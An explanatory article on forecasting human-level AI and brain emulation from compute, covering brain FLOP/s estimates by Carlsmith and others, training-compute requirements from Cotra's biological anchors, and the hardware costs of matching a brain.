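# Projected compute requirements for human-level AI and timelines for digital personality emulation

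## What is being estimated, and the units used

Compute-based forecasting estimates when future AI will arrive from the hardware it would need. A forecaster estimates how much computation the human brain does each second, works out what computer could match it, and projects the year in which somebody could afford that computer. Forecasters can use the same method to estimate when a program could behave like a particular person.

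In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a roadmap for copying human brains into software. They estimated that this would take hardware capable of between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second (10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros). Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed the field in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and could not narrow that range, because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. AI chips have doubled their performance per dollar roughly every two and a half years since the early 2010s, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing. At that pace, hardware for the high end of the range would become affordable about 125 years after hardware for the low end.

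### Three targets

Forecasts often run together three things that need quite different inputs.

Human-level AI is a system that can do what people can do. It doesn't resemble any particular person and need not work like a brain. The brain is only a reference point for estimating how much computing these abilities might take. Training the system takes the most computing.

A brain emulation reproduces one brain's behaviour by reproducing the internal causes of that behaviour. It needs both hardware and measurements of that brain, starting with the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which and through which synapses.

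A digital twin is a language model conditioned or trained on one person's data to answer as that person would. Because the language model already exists, adapting it to one person takes little extra computing. How closely a twin's answers match the person's is uncertain, and researchers study this by comparing twins with the people they imitate.

An estimated date for one of these milestones does not apply to the others. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, does about 10^15 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith judged in 2020 that this speed would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. On that estimate, hardware fast enough to match the brain has been on sale since 2022 for about $34,000. Nobody has run an emulation of a human brain on an H100, because nobody has a complete scan of one.

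### Copying causes and copying outputs

The distinction between the emulation and the twin comes from Sandberg and Bostrom, and Zanichelli and colleagues restate it. A simulation, given the same inputs and starting conditions as the original, produces the same outputs by whatever method. An emulation produces them by running the same internal chain of causes, modelled down to a chosen level of biological detail.

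Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text, so it can write in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain, or report that there was none.

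The reason is that a diary contains too little information. A diarist who writes 500 words a day for fifty years produces about nine million words, or some 50 megabytes of text. A brain has at least 10^14 synapses, and storing one byte about each would take two million times as much space. Much of that detail may have nothing to do with personality, so the ratio may overstate the loss, but very different brains could still have written the same diary. Training the model to admit ignorance would stop it from making things up, but would not recover the missing memory.

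This definition doesn't depend on accuracy, so a twin that answered every question correctly would still be a simulation, and a crude emulation could get most things wrong. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore treat faithfulness as something to measure afterwards. The diary case is an argument without experimental support, and a diary is a limited source. Months of interviews and messages would leave fewer gaps, and researchers can test how many fewer.

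Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of detail. A modeller can treat each neuron as a single electrical unit, divide it into compartments, or go down to molecules, and each step requires more computing. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Maximilian Schons, the physician who led the 2025 report, proposes that a biologically faithful emulation needs at least a verified wiring diagram, varied cell types, neurons with several compartments, chemical signalling and a virtual body. It also needs plasticity, the lasting change of synapses with experience, to learn and to remember things such as a conversation from the day before.

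The work then falls into this order:

1. Estimate the requirement, first as a running speed and then as the total work of training.
2. Project the supply, meaning how much computing money will buy in each future year.
3. Test both against what has happened since the forecasts came out.
4. Redo the sum for one person, once for an emulation and once for a digital twin.

Compute figures do not show whether a copy would be conscious or would be the same person as the original.

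### Units of computing

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication. FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it does per second. Someone who does one sum a second with pencil and paper works at 1 FLOP/s, and would need about 32 million years to do what an H100 does in one second. Many authors write "FLOPS" for the speed and "FLOPs" for the total number of operations, which are easy to confuse. The roadmap's range of 10^15 to 10^30 is in FLOP/s.

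A chip's speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number, and halving them roughly doubles the speed. The figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for the H100 is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. A factor of two makes little difference to a brain estimate, but it can easily make a comparison between two chips misleading.

Training a model and running it are different jobs with different bills. Learning a piano piece takes months; playing it takes four minutes. A language model starts with random settings on its connections, and training adjusts them over an enormous amount of text until its predictions improve. Running the finished model means using those settings to produce an answer. For an ordinary dense network, Epoch AI counts about 2 FLOP per connection for one pass from input to output. A training pass takes three times that, because the program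 must also work backwards through the network to find the corrections. With N connections and D tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), the two costs are:

- running: about 2 × N FLOP per token
- training: about 6 × N × D FLOP in total

Training a model with 100 billion connections on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating one token with the trained model takes 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so training takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

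One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they reached. In Epoch AI's worked example, 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's older V100, at 125 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, come to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. For Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 60,000 times as much and enough to occupy a single Nvidia H100 at full speed for nearly 16,000 years.

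An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is a rate of computation while running. Converting it into a total for training requires further assumptions, which account for much of the disagreement about human-level AI. Similarly, an emulation needs compute to fit the model to measurements and then to run it. Zanichelli and colleagues give figures only for running, because they found no benchmarks from which to estimate the compute needed for fitting.

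### Memory and bandwidth

Besides fast arithmetic, a chip needs enough memory to hold the data it is working on and enough memory bandwidth, which is the rate at which data moves between memory and the processor. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of fast memory and a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so the chip needs about 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory once.

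A dense language model stored at one byte per connection could fill the 80 gigabytes. To write one token for one user, the chip would have to read every connection, which takes those 24 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes about a tenth of a millisecond. The arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time, so operators serve many users at once and use each read for all of them. Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth often limits the running of AI models more than arithmetic does.

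Counting only FLOP/s can therefore overstate or understate growth in computing capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, over thirty years, peak chip speed has risen about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. They also find that processing power grew about 42,400-fold between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, while memory grew only 540-fold. A brain emulation forecast based on FLOP/s alone will be too early if memory is the limiting factor. By contrast, according to the latest figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and communication between chips, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

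### Better algorithms and effective compute

Researchers also find ways to get the same result with less computing, which is usually called algorithmic progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes it as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability, through better algorithms or better data.

The pace of algorithmic progress is disputed. The standard estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold annual reduction for models from 2023 to 2025. Over five years, a threefold annual gain compounds to about 240-fold, and a 16-fold gain to about a million-fold. The two estimates measure slightly different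 things. The higher one includes the extra training that developers add after the main run, and it tracks how quickly the compute needed to match earlier models falls, which may differ from the rate at which the best models improve.

Effective compute is the physical FLOP multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a forecasting tool, uses "effective FLOP" to mean the physical FLOP that a developer would have needed if algorithms had not improved. For example, a laboratory that uses ten times the physical FLOP after two years of threefold annual algorithmic progress has 90 times the effective compute. The figure is meaningful only with a stated base year, and it includes all the uncertainty about algorithmic progress.

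### The H100-equivalent

Companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it is based on paper specifications and leaves out memory.

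The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At 10^15 FLOP/s per H100, that is 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is six orders of magnitude above the bottom of Sandberg and Bostrom's range and almost nine below the top.

### The brain in numbers

The brain works through neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses called spikes, and synapses, the junctions where one neuron's spike affects the next. The usual count for the human brain is 86 billion neurons. About 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume, and about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex.

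The commonly cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is based on four brains, all from men. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) recalculated the statistics and found that a sample this small can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women used the same method and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. This hardly matters for a compute estimate, because the range from 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two.

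Synapses are harder to count. Estimates for the whole brain run from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or 10^14 to 10^15. The most precise figure, 164 trillion give or take 17%, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cerebral cortex. That is roughly ten thousand synapses per cortical neuron.

Neurons are slow compared with chips. In recordings from the human cortex and hippocampus, mostly from patients undergoing treatment, the average baseline rate is often 0.5 to 4 spikes a second. Some cortical neurons reach 10 to 20 a second or more during a task. The brain's computing power comes from the number of synapses active at once, so estimates of its computation usually start from synapses and spikes. The number of FLOP needed to model one spike arriving at one synapse is much less certain than any of these counts.

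## Estimating how much computation matches the human brain

Neurons don't add and multiply stored numbers the way a chip does, so nobody can measure a brain's FLOP/s directly. Researchers can instead estimate how much computing power would be enough for a well-designed program to do the brain's cognitive work. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most detailed attempt at this. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, worked for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations.

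An amount of computation that is enough to match the human brain may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when there is only one old bridge to learn from. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is equivalent to makes little sense until someone specifies what the bricks have to do.

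He tried four methods: modelling neurons and synapses, scaling up from a brain region whose job a machine can already do, working out how much computation the brain's energy supply allows, and comparing the brain's internal communication with a computer's.

### Counting synapses and spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. A chemical process inside a neuron can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals the neuron sends. A program that reproduces every neuron's outgoing signals could therefore ignore most of the chemistry and still perform the brain's tasks.

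Most of the signalling consists of spikes arriving at synapses, so the basic sum is:

synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. Carlsmith assumes that neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, so synapses receive a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second.

Each spike that arrives at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. A program can represent this with a single addition, or 1 FLOP. Published estimates of the precision of synapses and voltages range from under 1 bit to about 7 bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. A single addition leaves out the way a real synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP per spike covers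 this and leaves some room for unknown factors.

- low: 10^14 synapses × 0.1 spikes × 1 FLOP = 10^13 FLOP/s
- high: 10^15 synapses × 1 spike × 100 FLOP = 10^17 FLOP/s

The neurons must also combine their inputs and either fire or not fire, and simulating this can take as much computation as simulating the synapses. There are at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but a synapse in this model requires computation only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second. Many simulators update every neuron a thousand times a second or more, which roughly offsets the larger number of synapses.

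| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off from artificial networks, every 10 ms | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model, every 1 ms | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, every 0.1 ms | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Deep network imitating a detailed cortical neuron | 20 billion | about 2 × 10^21 |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the electrical currents that produce a neuron's spike with differential equations. Carlsmith thinks it has more detail than the brain's tasks require and uses it for the top of his range. By default, he uses Eugene Izhikevich's model, which needs less computation and, Izhikevich reports, can reproduce the main firing patterns of real neurons.

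Learning adds a third compute requirement, because synapses change with experience. The simplest learning rules strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on its two sides, which takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. If the brain learned the way most artificial networks do, it would need two or three times as much compute as a fixed network. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning, which keeps the total between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s.

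Here is a sum with values from the middle of these ranges:

- synapses: 3 × 10^14 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- learning: 3 × 10^14 spikes a second × 3 FLOP = 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s
- neurons: 86 billion × 13,000 FLOP/s = 1.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s

The total is 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, and nearly half of it comes from the neurons.

This estimate leaves out the brain's other signals, some of which clearly matter. Neuropeptides are molecules that drift between cells and change how whole groups of neurons respond. But a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them, so they should add little to an estimate that already covers every spike. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. If each took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would at most double the computation needed for neurons. Carlsmith is less sure about electrical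 synapses, which pass current directly between cells and might require computation at every time step. He leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

### The assumptions that move the answer

Recordings often show baseline rates of 0.5 to 4 spikes a second, which is mostly above Carlsmith's range. He prefers lower rates because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that cortical neurons averaging 1.8 spikes a second would need more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, and by one estimate more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex rarely fire. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the high estimate for synaptic computation would rise tenfold, to 10^18 FLOP/s.

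Older estimates often used much higher rates. In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second each to get 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2005 he again counted about 10^16 synaptic events a second, but allowed 1,000 calculations for each to cover interactions between inputs inside a neuron. He offered the result, 10^19 calculations a second, as an upper bound for simulating a person's brain in enough detail to capture the personality. At Carlsmith's firing rates, 1,000 calculations per event would give between 10^16 and 10^18 calculations a second.

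How often synapses are updated makes a bigger difference to the estimate. Carlsmith counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, while some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at 1 FLOP per synapse per step. Parts of an owl's hearing system are sensitive to differences of less than 10 microseconds, and using steps that short throughout the brain would multiply the requirement by another 100. Carlsmith suspects that such precision is rare.

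The compute needed for learning is also hard to estimate, and Carlsmith counts it among the largest uncertainties in the method. Many learning processes take seconds or minutes, which suggests that modeling them takes little compute, but a slow change can depend on chemistry that a program has to track continuously. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, suggested that the brain may also learn by adjusting ion channels, the pores that let current into a cell. There are many more ion channels than synapses.

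Dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs, may do some processing before the signal reaches the cell body. Carlsmith gives an example, suggested by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, of why this might add little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, adding them up and applying one non-linear step, such as a threshold, takes about 1,010 FLOP if the step takes 10. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, and the results are combined at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because dendrites form a tree, there cannot be more branching points than inputs, so even the most elaborate tree would need about eleven times as much computation as the simple neuron.

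The argument holds only if the program already processes every input at every step. If it processes inputs only when they spike but has to recompute the branches every millisecond, then 100 branches per neuron could increase the computation a hundredfold.

### The case for far more computation, and far less

The deep network in the last row of the table is the best evidence that neurons do much more computation than Carlsmith counts. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a very detailed simulation of one cortical neuron. A network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to do this, and running it takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. When they removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough, so the complexity seems to come from those receptors and how they affect the dendrites.

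Running the larger network for each of 10^11 neurons would take 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a million times Carlsmith's default. Carlsmith gives several reasons for not relying on this figure. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough. They were also predicting individual spikes to the millisecond, and the brain may not need that accuracy. And the difficulty of predicting something doesn't show how much useful computing it does. Forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, teaching a living neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be strong evidence for the high figure.

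Carlsmith's strongest reason for thinking that his range may be too high is that the same method would greatly overestimate a chip's computation. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at roughly 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow 1 FLOP per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the chip's actual speed of about 10^14 FLOP/s. Estimates based on counting neurons' activity could also be too high, because neurons are noisy and large groups of them often seem to carry the same few signals. In one study, the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons varied along only about ten dimensions. If a program could represent the groups without simulating individual cells, it might need much less than 10^13 FLOP/s.

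The chip comparison is limited because neuroscientists don't know what most brain circuits are doing, so they can't tell which details are safe to drop. With a V100, we know what the chip is for and can check that nothing important happens below the level of arithmetic. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, they could not recover a meaningful account of how it processed information.

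### Scaling up from part of the brain

A second method starts from a job that machines can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec used the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that carries out the first stage of vision. About a million nerve fibres carry its results to the brain. In Moravec's experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations, and he allowed ten detections a second for each fibre:

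10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations a second

Hans Moravec estimated that the brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina and rounded this to 100,000. He multiplied that by his estimate for the retina, 10^9 calculations a second, to get 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain.

Both steps in Moravec's estimate are open to question. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina adapts to changes in light, anticipates motion and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. The scaling factor is also uncertain, because the brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Depending on the basis of comparison, scaling up Moravec's retina estimate gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second for the brain.

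More recent models of the retina imply much higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends out, and Carlsmith estimates that covering a whole retina with such networks would take 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling this up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. He treats this as only weak evidence for a higher figure, because nobody had shown that the networks needed to be so large and he was unsure how the compute they require would grow from a few cells to a million.

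Image recognition gives a third starting point. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier that roughly matched people on a standard test, uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith multiplies this by 100 because people cope better with unfamiliar images and recognise many more kinds of object. He then assumes that this work uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the whole brain's, and scales up to get 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other values for the multiplier and the percentage give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

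Carlsmith admits that he more or less made up these two numbers. Image classifiers and brains may be too different for it to make sense to ask what share of the brain a classifier replaces. Still, estimates of this kind from other tasks have tended to be fairly low. Kurzweil got 10^14 from software for locating sounds and 10^15 from a simulation of part of the cerebellum. Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the brain regions that do similar work and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity.

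### What the brain's energy supply allows

The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics limits how much information a system can erase with that. The limit comes from a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer set out in 1961. Erasing a bit means forcing it into one state, such as 0, whatever it was before. Two possible states become one, so the device becomes more orderly. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total disorder of the device and its surroundings to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered, which means that the device must give off heat. The minimum heat for each erased bit is:

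k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain using 20 joules a second can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so with 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's power could therefore do about 10^21 FLOP/s. Current multiplier circuit designs erase about 500 bits per multiplication, which would reduce this to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

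This is not a strict ceiling on the compute needed to match the brain, because the brain may not compute in anything like ordinary FLOP. In principle, a computer can avoid nearly all erasure by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. If the brain worked like that, it could do more computation than the limit suggests.

Most of the experts who discussed this with Carlsmith doubted it, because the brain wastes so much energy. A single cortical spike gives off at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Even one molecule of ATP, which cells use as fuel, releases about 36 times that minimum. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of these molecules a second. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who advised Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would put the requirement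 below 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments like this more convincing than the appeal to Landauer's principle. However, these arguments rest on judgements about biology, and at least one expert thought that some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

### Comparing communication

The last method estimates the brain's computation from the rate at which information moves around it, assuming that a well-designed system balances communication with arithmetic. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 bytes a second over long distances. The V100 moves about 10^12 bytes a second to and from its memory and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If the brain is no better than a V100 at communication, perhaps it is no better at computing either, which would mean 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

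Comparing memory gives a very different answer. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

*Brain performance in FLOPS*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, estimates the brain's computing power from a standard measure of communication in supercomputers, the number of links in a large random network that a machine can follow each second. Counting each spike at a synapse as one link, the group puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 links a second. Eight supercomputers had fairly similar ratios of arithmetic to communication, and applying that ratio to the brain gives about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This amounts to about 500 FLOP per spike at a synapse, a number based only on how those eight machines were built. Carlsmith did not check either estimate closely and gives them little weight.

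### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain at any cognitive task, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%, which leaves room for a substantial chance that the requirement lies between the two figures. His median estimate for running a model that works in a reasonably brain-like way is also 10^15 FLOP/s.

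These are one person's degrees of belief, and he warns that the experts willing to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. AI Impacts has collected published estimates ranging from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, but it has not reviewed the literature in depth since 2015. Much of the spread comes from people answering different questions. The highest figures are for simulating the brain's biology in great detail, which is also why the much higher upper figures for brain emulation don't contradict Carlsmith's estimates.

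One objection is that an AI need not perform the same computations as the brain. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes an enormous number of spikes, while a chip does it with one FLOP. Carlsmith accepts this, so he claims only that his figure of 10^15 FLOP/s is enough. A dense language model with 100 billion connections can generate ten tokens a second on 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, one five-hundredth of that figure. Christiano replies that human abilities are very broad, and that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, matching everything people can do may not take much less computation than the brain uses. Carlsmith did not investigate this.

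An AI could also need more than 10^15 FLOP/s to do the same work, because evolution may have found better software than engineers will. None of the four methods estimates how hard the right software is to find or how much computation it would take to train.

### The same figure in chips

In 2020, reaching 10^15 FLOP/s took ten V100 GPUs at about $10,000 each. It now takes one H100 at about $34,000, if the chip runs at its peak speed.

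Real programs rarely reach a chip's peak speed. At 30% utilisation, the job takes four H100s, or about $136,000. An H100 running a large language model for a single user reaches under 1% of its peak, and at that rate the job would take about 150 chips, or about $5 million. Carlsmith deliberately set this problem aside by assuming sufficient memory and bandwidth.

Memory is the bigger expense for a program that stores a separate number for every synapse. At one byte each, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would fill the fast memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, which would cost roughly $40 million to $425 million. Izhikevich could not store all the synapses in his own brain simulation, so he had the computer regenerate the brain's wiring at every time step. An AI that does the same tasks by other means might need far less memory.

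Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, would provide 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 30% utilisation. That is enough arithmetic for 450,000 human brains if Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain is right, but for less than half of one if a brain requires 10^21 FLOP/s.

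## Turning a brain estimate into a training requirement

Even if one H100 is fast enough to match the brain, as Carlsmith's central estimate implies, it still needs a program, and the programs that come closest to human abilities are created by training. To predict when human-level AI will arrive, a forecaster also needs to know how much compute that training would take.

In 2020 nobody had trained such a model, so there was no record of how much compute the training would take. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated the amount from biology instead. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, as Carlsmith did. TAI stands for transformative AI, which in her report means AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. She thought a single model could do this only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person,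 so her target is close to human-level AI.

Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors are six quantities that might indicate how much training is enough. She weighted each one by her probability that it is the right guide. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
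| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Network with as many settings as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
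| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

### The lifetime anchor

The simplest anchor treats growing up as a training run. Cotra takes the brain's speed as 10^15 FLOP/s and allows about 32 years, or 10^9 seconds, for an infant to become an adult at peak productivity:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only ten times the compute DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, and one five-hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

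Cotra multiplies 10^24 by a thousand because programs learn much less than people do from the same experience. She calls this step somewhat arbitrary. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 400,000 years of StarCraft, while a professional player trains for a few years. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution built in, such as what a face looks like, and a program would have to learn this or get it from its designers.

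She then lowers the probability of amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She argues that if 10^23 FLOP had been enough, some company would have trained a transformative model already, so she gives no probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP and reduces the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raises its median from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP.

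The argument depends on companies recognising a profitable training run before anyone has shown that it works. Cotra grants that markets aren't always that efficient, but she still counts the argument heavily against this anchor and gives it a weight of only 5%. She adds that programs have consistently needed far more examples than people to learn a similar skill.

### Working through a neural network anchor

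The three neural network anchors start from the brain's speed but not from the length of a childhood. Cotra asks how much data a network of roughly the brain's size would need if data requirements kept growing as they had for smaller networks. Her formula is:

training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the computation the model does per second of experience. P is its number of parameters, the adjustable settings on its connections. The term 1,700 × P^0.8 is the number of data points the model needs. H is the horizon length, the number of seconds of experience in one data point.

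Here is the sum for the medium-horizon anchor, using the middle value of each input.

1. Running speed: F is 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Cotra's estimate for the brain, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less efficient than the brain's.
2. Parameters: typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each pass from input to output, and 0.1 to 10 passes a second should be enough to keep up with human speech and reactions. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which makes P about 3 × 10^14. The brain has a similar number of synapses.
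3. Data: 1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 is about 6.5 × 10^14 data points, or roughly two for each parameter.
4. Horizon: H is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds.

10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14 ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

Cotra's own median is about 3 × 10^34, seven times lower, because she combined whole probability distributions instead of multiplying their middle values.

The result is 200 billion times the unadjusted lifetime figure. A factor of ten comes from the faster running speed. The rest comes from experience, since the network would need about 660 billion years of it, or 20 billion human lifetimes of 32 years. Whether a brain-sized network needs that much experience depends on the data formula, which Cotra had to extrapolate from far smaller models.

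### Horizon length

Horizon length is how much experience passes before the learner can tell whether its action was good. Feedback is immediate when a language model predicts the next word, but may take years when someone starts a company. Because each data point lasts one full horizon, a horizon a thousand times longer means training takes a thousand times as much compute.

Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She divided the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale. Short horizons run from one second to 17 minutes, medium ones from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and long ones from about 12 days to about 32 years. Their middle values are 32 seconds, 8.8 hours and one year.

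Many useful tasks have a short horizon. Cotra expected models trained on quick feedback to handle customer service calls and help with programming. She thought they could automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work people do, measured by economic value.

Cotra argued for long horizons because she expected that a transformative model would have to develop its own, better way of learning during training, a process researchers call meta-learning. Programmers train networks by gradient descent, which makes a small correction to the parameters after each batch of examples. This method needs far more examples than a person does, and decades of work had not changed that much. Natural selection produced human learning ability by testing it over whole generations of months or years. Finding out which of two models learns better might take about as long.

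By 2020 nobody had built a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. Cotra's explanation, which fits her formula, was that training one would cost more than anyone would spend to teach a program to learn games. She assumed a one-hour horizon and a network somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP/s. Training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her 2020 price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

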